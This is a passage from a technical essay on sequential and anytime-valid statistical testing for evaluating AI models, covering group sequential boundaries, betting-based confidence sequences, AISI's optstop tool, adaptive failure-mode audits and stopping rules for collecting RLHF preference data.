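| 200 | 0.0158 | 118 | 0.0013 | 124 |
| 300 | 0.0158 | 172 | 0.0084 | 174 |
| 400 | 0.0158 | 225 | 0.0226 | 224 |
| 500 | 0.0158 | 278 | 0.0413 | 274 |

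When converted from p-values to vote leads, the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are nearly the same at every look, between 46 and 48 votes. A lead of that size is very large after 100 votes but modest after 500. Pocock's rule requires a lead that grows from 26 votes at the first look to 56 at the last.

The choice of rule matters if, for example, A gets 275 of 500 votes. A wins under an ordinary test, which requires 273, and under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, but not under Pocock's, which gives up some power at the end for a better chance of stopping early. To detect a 55% win rate with 90% power, a single test needs about 1,050 votes. With five looks, the maximum rises to about 1,075 for O'Brien–Fleming and 1,260 for Pocock. If the true win rate is 55%, Pocock's test stops at its first look about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for O'Brien–Fleming, and usually ends sooner despite its larger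 maximum.

If a five-look Pocock test stops at the third look with an ordinary p-value of 0.01, the evaluator can claim significance at the 5% level but cannot report 0.01 as the p-value of the whole procedure.

### When the looks don't come on schedule

Votes rarely arrive in exact hundreds. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the 5% error rate as a budget that the evaluator spends over the course of the collection. The evaluator chooses a spending function in advance, which gives the total share of the budget available by each point. One that closely resembles Pocock's rule is

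$$\alpha(t) = 0.05 \, \ln\left(1 + (e-1)\,t\right)$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the planned maximum collected so far. It rises from zero at the start to 0.05 at the end.

Suppose the planned maximum is 500 votes, with the first look after 120 and the second after 310. At 120 votes, $t$ is 0.24 and the function gives 0.0173, which is the p-value threshold for that look. At 310 votes the function gives a total of 0.0363, which leaves 0.0190 for false positives that first appear at the second look. The p-value threshold for the second look is about 0.023. It can be higher than 0.0190 because some of the results that would pass it have already ended the collection at the first look.

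A function that resembles the O'Brien–Fleming rule leaves most of the 5% error budget for later looks. Halfway through, it has used about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the Pocock version.

Error spending lets the times and number of looks vary, but not in response to the results. An evaluator who finds A just short of the threshold and schedules another look 20 votes later is using the outcome to choose the timing, which the calculation doesn't allow for. The evaluator also can't extend the maximum sample size after a disappointing final look, because the looks have already used up the whole 5% error allowance.

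### Sequential testing on a leaderboard

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied group sequential testing to stored outputs from 206 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Their procedure started with 600 of the 14,400 examples, added 100 at a time and used a Pocock spending function. They proposed six stopping criteria, and the last column of the table gives the error each is likely to cause in the runs it ends.

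| Criterion | Stop when | Likely error in the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Two models differ significantly | Difference too large |
| Equivalence | The difference is within a margin too small to matter | Difference too small |
| Precision | The interval around a model's score is narrow enough | Little |
| Threshold crossing | A score is confidently above or below a set value | Score too far from that value |
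| Futility | A worthwhile difference has become unlikely | Difference too small |
| Diminishing returns | More examples would add little precision | Little |

For single scores, Arviv and colleagues measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added examples, averaging over ten random orders. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on each side took about 15% of the full set, 2.5 points about 20%, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. More examples then made little difference, narrowing the interval from about 1.45 points on each side with 8,000 examples to 1.35 with all 14,400. The benchmark's score is an unweighted average over several datasets, so the small and variable ones limit its precision however many examples the large ones contribute.

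Most of the 80% reduction in examples comes from accepting a wider interval, not from stopping adaptively. A fixed sample one-fifth the size would have given roughly the same precision, 2.5 points, for a typical model. The advantage of the adaptive rule is that nobody needs to know beforehand how much a model's scores will vary.

The comparison of models has a similar problem. Arviv and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. Their adaptive method separated 76% of the pairs at the 95% confidence level, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. But the adaptive method could continue to all 14,400 examples, twelve times as many. A single test on the full set would have more power than the sequential one, so the gap between 76% and 55% largely reflects the difference in sample size. A fairer test would give the fixed method the same average number of examples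 as the adaptive one.

The stronger result is that the sample size adjusted to the gap between the two models. When they differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Comparisons between models less than 1.2 points apart typically ran to the end without a significant result. Treating models within 2 points of each other as equivalent let many of these close comparisons end sooner.

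Combining stopping criteria can save more. In one experiment, Arviv and colleagues dropped any model clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This removed 86 models early and used 30% of the total budget, compared with 50% without the cut-off. In a simulation where a new model would replace the production model only if it was at least 2 points better, stopping for success or futility used 63% of the examples on average.

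### Stopping "for any reason"

Arviv and colleagues claim that evaluators can, in principle, stop "for any reason" without losing the statistical guarantees. This is true of the Type I error rate if the evaluator checks the results only at the planned looks. Only a result past the threshold counts as a difference. Stopping before then can't add false positives, whether the money ran out or A's narrow lead looked good, because the evaluator only gives up later chances to declare a difference.

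Confidence intervals also keep their stated coverage if the evaluator widens them to match the test. With five Pocock looks, each interval extends 2.41 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. There is then about a 95% chance that all five contain the true value, so the coverage holds whichever one the evaluator reports. Confidence sequences extend this guarantee from a few planned looks to every sample size.

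Arviv and colleagues explain that the method's guarantee holds only if the number of looks is fixed in advance. An evaluator who adds a sixth look to a five-look Pocock test and keeps the old threshold will exceed the 5% limit on false positives.

The guarantee doesn't cover the reported score. Suppose A's true win rate is 55% and the evaluator uses the Pocock rule from the earlier table. About 7% of campaigns stop with A ahead after the first 100 votes, and A's average share in these is about 65%. The widened interval for 65 votes out of 100 runs from 53.5% to 76.5%, which includes the true 55%, but a leaderboard that shows only the 65% would overstate A's win rate by 10 percentage points.

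The guarantee also does not cover many pairs at once. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that comparing several models in pairs needs a further correction, which they left out for simplicity. Five equally good models form ten pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of a false difference, roughly 29% of such rankings will contain at least one. This is lower than the risk for ten independent tests, because the pairs share models, but nearly six times the nominal rate. The 50 models in Arviv and colleagues' pairwise experiment form 1,225 possible pairs.

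### Stopping at a target precision

An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's score rather than pick a winner can stop when the interval around the score narrows to a chosen width. In a head-to-head vote, this rule favours neither model, because the width doesn't depend on which one is ahead.

Some bias remains because the interval for a pass-or-fail score is narrower near 0% and 100%. A run that happens to look extreme reaches the target sooner, before later trials can pull it back. With a true rate $\mu$ and an average of $\mathbb{E}[N]$ trials, the identity that links bias to the length of collection gives approximately

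$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_N}{N}\right] - \mu \approx \frac{2\mu - 1}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

The bias is zero when the true pass rate is 50%. For a model with a true pass rate of 90% and a precision target of 5 points on each side, evaluation takes about 138 trials and the score is on average about 0.6 points too high. A model with a true pass rate of 10% would score about 0.6 points too low. Tightening the target to 2.5 points cuts the bias to about 0.15 points.

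That approximation fails when evaluators start checking too early. A model with a 90% pass rate passes all of its first ten trials 35% of the time. Because $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$ is then zero, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, and the evaluation ends with a score of 100%. A model with a 10% pass rate is equally likely to end with a score of zero, which is the more serious mistake in a test for a dangerous capability.

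A minimum sample size and a better interval both help. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval after ten straight passes is 28 points wide. It doesn't fall below 10 points until the 34th straight pass, and a model with a 90% pass rate gets its first 34 items right only 2.8% of the time.

Precise scores for two models may still not show which is better. If two independent scores each have a margin of error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.5.

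### How optstop decides

AISI's optstop applies precision targets at two levels: the individual item and the group, which is usually one model on one task. A model may attempt an item several times, and optstop skips the remaining attempts once the interval for that item is narrow enough. When the group reaches its target, optstop ends the evaluation of that task. By default, optstop uses 97% credible intervals. The validation experiments in *Knowing When to Stop* set the group target at a total width of 5 points, or 2.5 on each side.

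For pass-or-fail scores, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical model, which gives each item its own success rate but assumes that the rates are related:

$$s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\theta_i) \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_g, \sigma_g)$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of successes in $n_i$ trials on item $i$, $\theta_i$ is the model's success rate on that item, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ describe the centre and spread of the rates. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. The software estimates $\mu_g$, $\sigma_g$ and every $\theta_i$ together. An item with only one or two trials gets an estimate close to the group's average, while the estimate for an item with many trials depends mostly on its own results. This lets the software combine items that stopped at different times. The group's score is the average of the estimated $\theta_i$.

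That average covers only the items the model has attempted. In one validation run on 198 science questions, a model that answered about half correctly reached the target precision after 815 trials. If every trial had been an independent draw, the same precision would have taken about 1,880. The interval can be narrower because repeated trials measure each chosen question well, but it leaves out most of the random variation from which questions were chosen. It therefore describes something closer to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy.

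A simulation in the paper illustrates the difference. It drew items from a population and calculated 94% intervals, but these contained the population's average only about 80% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes the gap to small samples and to the indirect way of estimating the average. The simulation's settings suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the intervals did not account for the choice of items. With ten trials per item, the choice of items and the randomness of the answers contributed equally to the variance. An interval that accounted only for the randomness of the answers would contain the population's average about 82% of the time, close to what the simulation found.

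The paper also uses the argument that a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule. It acknowledges that this doesn't strictly apply to individual items, whose prior changes with the data, but argues that the prior has negligible influence by the time sampling stops for an item. The group-level model has a fixed prior, so its posterior is calibrated under early stopping to the extent that the prior is realistic.

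If the precision target is out of reach, optstop can stop when the interval has stabilised. It fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper. The widths level off even while the interval is wide, and four times as much data would still halve it, so AISI's *Optimal stopping*, an introduction to the tool, overstates the case when it says that the data at this point have "nothing more to tell us". At the default settings, the stabilisation rule would not have ended any of the nine main validation runs. A separate test on synthetic data triggered it only after the researcher made the slope threshold 100 times looser.

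The last part of the rule is a safeguard for models that almost never succeed, because a single success can show that a model has a dangerous capability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target works like a 1-point target. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 30% chance of failing 120 trials in a row, but almost no chance of failing 910.

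Those two numbers come from a test of the safeguard on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, and with it, after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%. But the test activated the safeguard whenever the estimate was below 10%, not the default 1%. With the default, the safeguard might not have prevented the early stop, because the 2.7% estimate was above the limit. The main validation runs didn't test the safeguard at all, because their lowest success rate was about 5%.

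Evaluators can try optstop without giving up any data. In retrospective mode, they run it on a finished evaluation and compare the score at the stopping point with the full score. In shadow mode, the evaluation runs to the end while optstop records where it would have stopped. AISI suggests switching on live stopping only after these checks. The items must come in random order, because a benchmark that starts with its easy questions could stop before reaching the hard ones. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the feature that optstop uses, the log lists every skipped trial, which could help an auditor.

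### Ten repetitions and the size of the saving

The main validation covered pass-or-fail scores, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores, each at low, middle and high performance. Each of the nine settings was planned to have 200 items with ten repetitions, or 2,000 trials, though one had 1,980 because two items failed to load. All nine ran in shadow mode. The software would have stopped after 54 to 857 trials, 57% to 97% fewer than planned. On a scale of 0 to 100, the early score differed from the full one by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

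The paper describes the overall conclusions as equivalent to those of the full runs. Its pooled estimate of the change caused by stopping is only 0.03 points, but positive and negative changes can cancel out when averaged. Of the nine settings tested separately, six met the test for equivalence and three were undecided. For ratings, optstop tracks the most common rating, while evaluators usually report the mean. When the researcher replayed the three ratings runs in 15 random orders each, the interval contained the full run's mean in only 13 of 45 cases, compared with all 90 cases for the other two types of score.

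The percentage saved depends heavily on the planned number of repetitions, which was ten. The software went through all the items once before repeating any, so the same stopping points can be compared with shorter plans, as the table does for four of the settings.

| Setting | Trials before stopping | Saved with 10 repetitions | With 5 | With 2 | With 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, low | 54 | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 73.0% |
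| Ratings, high | 152 | 92.4% | 84.8% | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Pass or fail, low | 318 | 84.1% | 68.2% | 20.5% | None |
| Ratings, middle | 857 | 57.2% | 14.3% | None | None |

With one trial per item, five of the nine settings would have saved nothing, including all three with pass-or-fail scores. A separate test with 100 items and five repetitions on each of three tasks saved 59.5% overall at the same precision target, and about half on the two pass-or-fail tasks. The conference abstract for *Knowing When to Stop* calls the ten-repetition plan "representative", while the full paper calls it "illustrative" and says that savings depend on the design.

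"Illustrative" is more accurate, at least for expensive agent tests, because the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards use five trials per task or fewer. AISI acknowledges that plans with fewer trials may save less, but argues that skipping even a few long trials can be worthwhile. Evaluators also have to weigh computing use against elapsed time. Ling and colleagues point out that testing in stages can take longer, because evaluators must wait for each batch of results before deciding whether to run the next.

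## Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

With an anytime-valid test, the evaluator can check after every vote, stop for any reason, and even start collecting again a month later, and the chance of a false positive still stays within 5%. A group sequential test keeps its error rate only if the evaluator sticks to the planned looks and the planned maximum sample size. But an anytime-valid test usually requires stronger evidence than a well-planned group sequential test before the evaluator can declare a difference.

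### Betting on the votes

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each vote, stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on A at even odds. A vote for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda$, and a vote for B multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. After $w$ votes for A and $l$ for B, the wealth is

$$W = (1+\lambda)^{w}(1-\lambda)^{l}$$

If the models are equal, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average for a gambler who can't borrow, so the average wealth at any stopping time is at most 1. The wealth is therefore an e-process, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as a quantity that is never negative, depends only on the data so far, and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis at every stopping time, including times that depend on the data.

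Ville's inequality generalizes the limit on misleading Bayes factors. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$. An evaluator who declares A better when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, each vote for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each vote for B by 0.8. The wealth reaches 20 if A wins the first 17 votes, or has 63 of the first 100, 118 of the first 200 or 283 of the first 500. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up from vote to vote. If A's true win rate is 60%, the average gain per vote is

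$$0.6\ln(1.2) + 0.4\ln(0.8) \approx 0.020$$

Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, reaching 20 takes roughly 149 votes. Polson and colleagues identify this growth rate as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

A fixed-sample test with the same one-sided 5% error rate needs about 210 votes for 90% power at a 60% win rate. The length of the betting test varies. Half of campaigns at that win rate reach the threshold of 20 within about 120 votes, but one in ten needs more than about 300. After 210 votes, just under 80% have reached it. The betting test usually finishes sooner, but an evaluator who can collect only 210 votes is more likely to detect the difference with the fixed-sample test.

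These figures are also optimistic, because 0.2 is the best possible stake for a 60% win rate. If the true rate is 55%, the same stake makes the logarithm of the wealth fall very slightly on average, even though A is better. The best stake would then be 0.1, and the wealth would take about 600 votes to reach 20.

The gambler can instead set the stake using the votes so far. One rule is to stake A's current lead divided by the number of votes plus two, and to bet on B when the lead is negative. The gambler's wealth then equals the Bayes factor with a flat prior. This rule adapts to any win rate and can detect a difference in either direction, but at a 60% win rate it typically needs about 280 votes instead of 149.

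Running one fixed bet on A and another on B also covers both directions, but it gives the evaluator two chances of a false positive. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand financial price charts, notes that such a pair can have a false positive rate of up to $2\alpha$ if each bet's rate is limited to $\alpha$. To keep the total at or below 5%, the evaluator can start each bet with half a unit and wait until their combined wealth reaches 20.

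### Stopping times and hindsight

An anytime-valid test even allows some kinds of hindsight. In *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) prove that three guarantees are equivalent: a 5% limit on ever making a false claim, on making one at a stopping time, and on making one at a moment chosen after the data are in. The 5% limit therefore holds even if the collector publishes only the first 640 of 1,000 votes, provided A's wealth had reached 20 by then.

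The equivalence doesn't extend to average wealth. The average wealth at a stopping time is at most 1, but the average peak wealth can be far higher. A reader who sees a wealth of 8 can treat it as the value of an e-process at a stopping time only if the collector didn't choose that point by looking back.

As with planned looks, the guarantee doesn't cover the observed score. If the true win rate is 60% and the gambler stakes 0.2, a campaign can end after 50 votes only if the observed win rate is at least 70%.

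### From bets to confidence sequences

A confidence sequence comes from running a separate game against every possible win rate. For a candidate rate $m$, the gambler multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(x - m)$$

where $x$ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The game is fair if $m$ is the true rate. To bet against a rate of 60%, for instance, the gambler might set $\lambda$ to −0.4. Votes for A then multiply the wealth by 0.84 and votes for B by 1.24, which average to 1 when A wins 60% of the time.

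The evaluator discards a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 20, and reports the remaining candidates as the interval. The interval misses the true rate only if the gambler reaches 20 in the game for the true rate. That game is fair, so this has at most a 5% chance of ever happening. In practice the gambler needs to bet in both directions. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, does this by splitting the starting money between an upward and a downward bet.

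Ramdas and colleagues give an explicit formula for normally distributed data, which also works for votes once halved, because a vote's standard deviation is at most 0.5. After $n$ votes the interval extends

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1+1/n)\,\ln\left((n+1)/\alpha^2\right)}{n}}$$

on each side of the observed share. The table compares this with an ordinary 95% interval in a close contest.

| Votes | Ordinary interval (points each side) | Confidence sequence (points each side) | Ratio |
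|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

For 275 votes out of 500, the confidence sequence runs from 47.2% to 62.8%, so unlike the ordinary interval, it doesn't rule out a tie. The sequence is wider because it must contain the true rate at every sample size at once. The law of the iterated logarithm makes some of the growth in the ratio unavoidable.

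An evaluator who expects to stop near 500 votes can tune the formula in advance so that the interval is narrowest there. The interval then extends 3.03 standard errors on each side instead of 3.50, compared with 2.41 for a Pocock design with five looks.

### When planned looks have more power

The gap between 2.41 and 3.03 comes from allowing for looks that the evaluator may never take. An anytime-valid test reserves part of its 5% false-positive rate for every vote, including votes beyond any realistic budget.

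With a true win rate of 55% and a limit of 1,075 votes, an O'Brien–Fleming test with five looks has 90% power. A betting test that combines one bet on A and one on B, each with the ideal stake of 0.1, detects the difference within the same limit about 81% of the time. If the models are equal, the betting test produces a false positive within that limit about 3.9% of the time, and most of its remaining false-positive allowance is for later votes that nobody will collect. An evaluator who doesn't know the ideal stake would detect a real difference less often.

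A group sequential test is therefore the better choice when an evaluator can set a maximum sample size and keep to a schedule. The betting test has lower power, but it is the better choice when they can't, for example when new funding might extend the collection or several people watch a live dashboard. It is also useful when a tester writes the next case after seeing the last answer, since a group sequential test usually assumes that the results don't influence which cases come next.

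### Auditing with cases chosen along the way

Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the tester decides which cases to test and when to stop as the audit proceeds. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. The tester picks a suspect group, draws a case from it at random, scores the answer, and chooses the next group.

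The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means the audit has found one. The auditor's null is that, within a budget of $m$ cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups that really are below the threshold. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

The simplest bet against the model's null hypothesis compares the accuracy threshold with a lower assumed accuracy. If the threshold is 85% and the gambler assumes 70%, each wrong answer doubles the wealth (0.30/0.15) and each right answer multiplies it by 0.82 (0.70/0.85). In a group where the model is right only 40% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about nine cases. But the wealth tends to shrink in a group with 80% accuracy, even though that group also fails the threshold.

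Zhou and colleagues therefore also try a version that estimates the accuracy from earlier cases. Two further versions, for auditors who need time to find a weak spot, divide the starting money among bets that begin at different cases, so early bets on healthy groups can't use it all up. The result is still an e-process, because a weighted average of e-processes is an e-process.

The auditor's null is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case $m$, no valid test can reject this null more often than its allowed error rate, even when the null is false, because the auditor might still find a failure with the remaining budget. Betting against the null therefore starts at case $m$. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because the two nulls can't both be true. Both can be false, however, when a failure mode exists and the auditor has missed it.

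In the main experiment, the researchers took 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether a system answered each correctly. The accuracy threshold was 85%. In the conditions with a failure mode, accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst condition to 60–77% in the mildest, while accuracy in the other subjects stayed at 85% or above. An automated auditor retrained a small neural network after every case to predict where the system would fail. Each audit had at most 250 cases, with $m$ set to 40, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times.

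The version that estimated the accuracy and divided its money among starting points detected failures most often. An auditor who already knew the failure's location needed only about 15 to 25 cases. In 100 runs with no failure mode, no method raised a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

The strategies fixed in advance were poor at finding the failure, so they often passed systems that had one. Each pass was statistically correct, because it meant only that this auditor wouldn't find a failure, but it could mislead readers about whether the system had one.

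The second experiment used real answers from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human annotators 88% of the time overall but 58% in its worst category, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same betting method again did best.

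Passing an audit certifies that a system has no failure mode only if the auditor is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that its strategy eventually converges on a failing group whenever one exists. Even then, the proof applies only as $m$ grows without limit, so an audit with a budget of 40 can't establish that there is no failure mode. A clean result also doesn't show whether the auditor was good enough. The cases must be random draws from the chosen group. If a tester writes them by hand or generates them with a language model, the conclusion applies to that source of cases, which may differ from real use.

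### Needing fewer observations

An evaluator can recover some of the lost efficiency by predicting each result and betting on the prediction error. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) base the predictions on earlier models' results on the same questions. Suppose a new model is predicted to average 70% overall and to have a 90% chance of answering the first question correctly. A correct answer then gives an estimate of 80% (70% plus the 10-point prediction error), and a wrong one gives −20% (70% minus 90 points). A single estimate can be an impossible score, but if questions are drawn at random, the estimates average to the true score even when the predictions are bad. Good predictions make the errors smaller, so the confidence sequence narrows faster.

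If some questions are more likely to come up than others, the method divides each surprise by the probability of drawing that question. A rarely drawn question can then change the estimate a lot, so the gambler has to keep every stake small to avoid bankruptcy. Hsu and Shekhar's alternative compares the predictions with the nearest set of success rates that would give the candidate score. It is the fastest valid method when the predictions are exactly right, but its performance drops more when they are wrong.

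Hsu and Shekhar tested both on banks of 500 questions with simulated models, some similar to the earlier models and some not. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and drawing them uniformly at random was often competitive with the elaborate rules. The paper is preliminary, and its software checks only a few hundred candidate scores, a shortcut they warn doesn't guarantee the stated coverage in general.

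The saving is larger in poker, because much of the noise comes from luck that an evaluator can calculate. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) studied language-model agents that cost \$0.07 to \$0.30 per hand. Suppose an agent's position is worth 1 big blind (a standard betting unit) on average across the possible next cards, but the card dealt makes it worth 3. The method subtracts the 2 big blinds of luck from the agent's result. It does the same for luck in the agent's own random choices, whose probabilities are known, but not in the opponent's.

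Across 15 agent setups and 71,439 hands, this reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Measuring an agent's winnings to within 1 big blind took a median of 74 times fewer hands with one kind of confidence sequence, but only 1.37 times fewer with another.

The smaller saving comes from an interval whose guarantee can be exact at every sample size. Such an interval must allow for the largest possible result of a hand, however rarely it occurs. If that is $B$, the interval extends at least

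$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}$$

on each side after $n$ hands. Players start with 200 big blinds, so getting within 1 takes at least 2,951 hands, even with no luck left in the results. Li and colleagues also haven't proved that 200 is the limit after the luck correction, so they present the 1.37 as descriptive. They did prove a limit for Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, where the exact interval never missed the true value in 400 luck-corrected runs.

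The 74-fold saving depends on an approximation that is accurate only in large samples. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries with no true advantage and checked each after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. An ordinary 95% interval gave a false positive for 61% of the entries. The approximate confidence sequence did so for 10.4%, about twice the stated 5%. The approximate sequence is better suited to quickly screening agents than to supporting a published claim that one agent is stronger.

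### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee holds only if the game is fair at every step under the null hypothesis. Repeated votes on the same prompt can break that condition. Suppose the models are equal on average across prompts, but all ten judges always agree on any one prompt. Each prompt then multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1.2^{10}$, about 6.2, or by $0.8^{10}$, about 0.11. Wealth passes 20 if A wins the first two prompts, and the chance of a false positive within four prompts is 37.5%. Shuffling the votes makes the clusters harder to see but doesn't remove the dependence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* solves this by betting once on each independent block, which here means betting on the average vote for each prompt.

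A model update during data collection changes what is being tested. Suppose A was better than B and the gambler's wealth had reached 15 when the developer replaced A with a version no better than B. The wealth would then have up to a 75% chance of reaching 20. Reaching 20 would still be valid evidence that A was better at some point during the collection, but not that the current version is better. To test the new version, the evaluator has to reset the wealth to 1 when the update happens. If the provider updates the model without telling anyone, the evaluator won't know when to reset it.

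The gambler must also choose each stake before seeing the vote. Choosing sides afterwards would turn 1 unit into more than 20 in 17 votes. A less obvious way to break this rule is to record all the votes and then report the wealth for whichever stake would have earned the most. That wealth reaches 20 whenever the z-score reaches about 2.45, at any sample size. At 500 votes, this takes only 278 votes for A. An evaluator who keeps looking will eventually cross that threshold, as with any fixed z-score threshold. Li and colleagues apply the same restriction to the luck correction, using data from each hand to improve the correction only for later hands.

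Reporting only the best of several tests brings back the multiple-testing problem. If there are no true differences, the chance that at least one of five independent e-processes reaches 20 can be as high as 22.6%, the same as for five ordinary tests at the 5% level. Raising the threshold to 100 keeps this chance within 5%. Another valid correction is to average all five e-processes and require the average to reach 20. Dropping a losing bet and starting again with fresh money counts as another test. Neither correction works if the evaluator doesn't disclose how many tests were run.

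Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* shows how demanding the correction can be. It compared four ways of generating answers, such as answering at once or sampling several attempts, on four tasks with three time limits. The leading method varied with the task and time limit, but no comparison reached an e-value of 20. The highest was 3.675, and the threshold for the full set of comparisons was 1,440.

There was too little evidence for any valid test to detect a difference, so this result doesn't show that e-processes are too cautious. In the comparison with the highest value, the two methods differed on only 3 of 120 prompts. A gambler who started with 1 unit, staked everything each time and won all three bets would have only 8 units, and an ordinary one-sided test would give a p-value of at least 0.125.

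Reporting on many subgroups has a similar drawback. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for an overall average with a set of sequences, one for each subgroup, that must all hold at once. In a simple symmetric case with ten subgroups, an overall interval assembled from the separate ones is at least 3.2 times as wide as the interval from the single sequence. An evaluator who needs only the overall score should therefore draw items in the right proportions and run a single sequence.

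In a finite benchmark, each item drawn changes the odds for the next. Suppose the null hypothesis is that A wins 50 of 100 items. If A has won 26 of the first 40, only 24 of the remaining 60 would be wins, so A has a 40% chance of winning the next item. A bet at even odds is no longer fair, and the gambler has to recalculate the odds after each draw. *CELEUS* handles this by testing each possible total score for the benchmark, and it also adjusts for items chosen with unequal probability.

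If each item has one fixed result, running every item gives the exact benchmark score. The model's generalized accuracy is still uncertain, so *CELEUS* widens its interval. If it sets aside half of the 5% error rate for this uncertainty, the extra margin is 6.6 points on each side for a 500-item benchmark and 1.2 points for a 14,400-item one. An evaluator who plans to stop when the interval narrows to 5 points on each side would run out of items on the smaller benchmark without reaching that target.

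## Stopping in the collection of human preferences

Developers ask people which of two responses is better. They use these comparisons to rank models and to train reward models, which predict the response people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The raw data look the same in both cases: a prompt, two responses and a vote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, connect the two uses through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response (or, in a ranking, each model) a score $r$, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A at

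$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% of judges prefer A, the gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Only the gaps are meaningful, since adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Stopping vote collection for a ranking at the wrong time misleads its readers. Hardly anyone reads the votes used to train a reward model, so any damage there appears in which responses the model learns to score highly.

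### What ends the collection

Many developers buy reward-model data from outside companies, and the contract determines how much they get. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an example of a smaller contract, worth about \$500,000, that delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The team refines its instructions in the first weeks and discards more of the early batches than of the later ones. It hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. The batches keep coming even if the model doesn't improve, because the supplier schedules its workers weeks or months ahead.

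A contract for a fixed amount of preference data sets a stopping point that doesn't depend on the results. If a team renews the contract because the last batches helped, the total amount collected does depend on them. Meta gathered the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages, but it's unclear from the number alone whether Meta had planned 14 or stopped when the gains ran out.

A team with its own annotators could stop collecting preferences when the reward model's accuracy levels off. Suppose it keeps 1,000 comparisons aside and checks after each batch how often the reward model picks the response people preferred. If the latest batch's true effect is to raise accuracy by one point, and the old and new versions disagree on 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, the measured change has a standard error of about one point and will be zero or negative roughly one time in six. A team that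 stops at the first batch without a measured improvement will therefore sometimes stop because of noise.

Stopping at a satisfactory win rate has the opposite problem. Suppose the team compares its newly trained model with the old one every week, using 500 fresh votes, and stops buying data once the new model's win rate reaches 55%. If the true win rate stays at 52%, the team still has a 46% chance of seeing 55% or more at least once in six weeks.

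None of these triggers changes an individual label. The team decides whether to buy a batch before seeing it, so by Wald's identity the labels collected favour each side at the usual rate, on average. Stopping therefore changes the size of the reward model's dataset but doesn't systematically slant it. But the accuracy or win rate that triggered the stop needs checking on fresh data.

Developers disclose little about how they decide when to stop collecting preferences. Lambert calls for more openness about how companies curate preference data, and points out that outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as its annotators' instructions intended. The contract schedule comes from his account of the industry. The accuracy and win-rate triggers are plausible but undocumented.

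### Stopping within one comparison

The choice of when to stop collecting votes on a single pair of responses can do more damage, because it changes the labels. The effects on reward models described below are inferences from the Bradley–Terry formula, not measurements. They assume that the reward model learns to reproduce the average label for pairs of the same kind.

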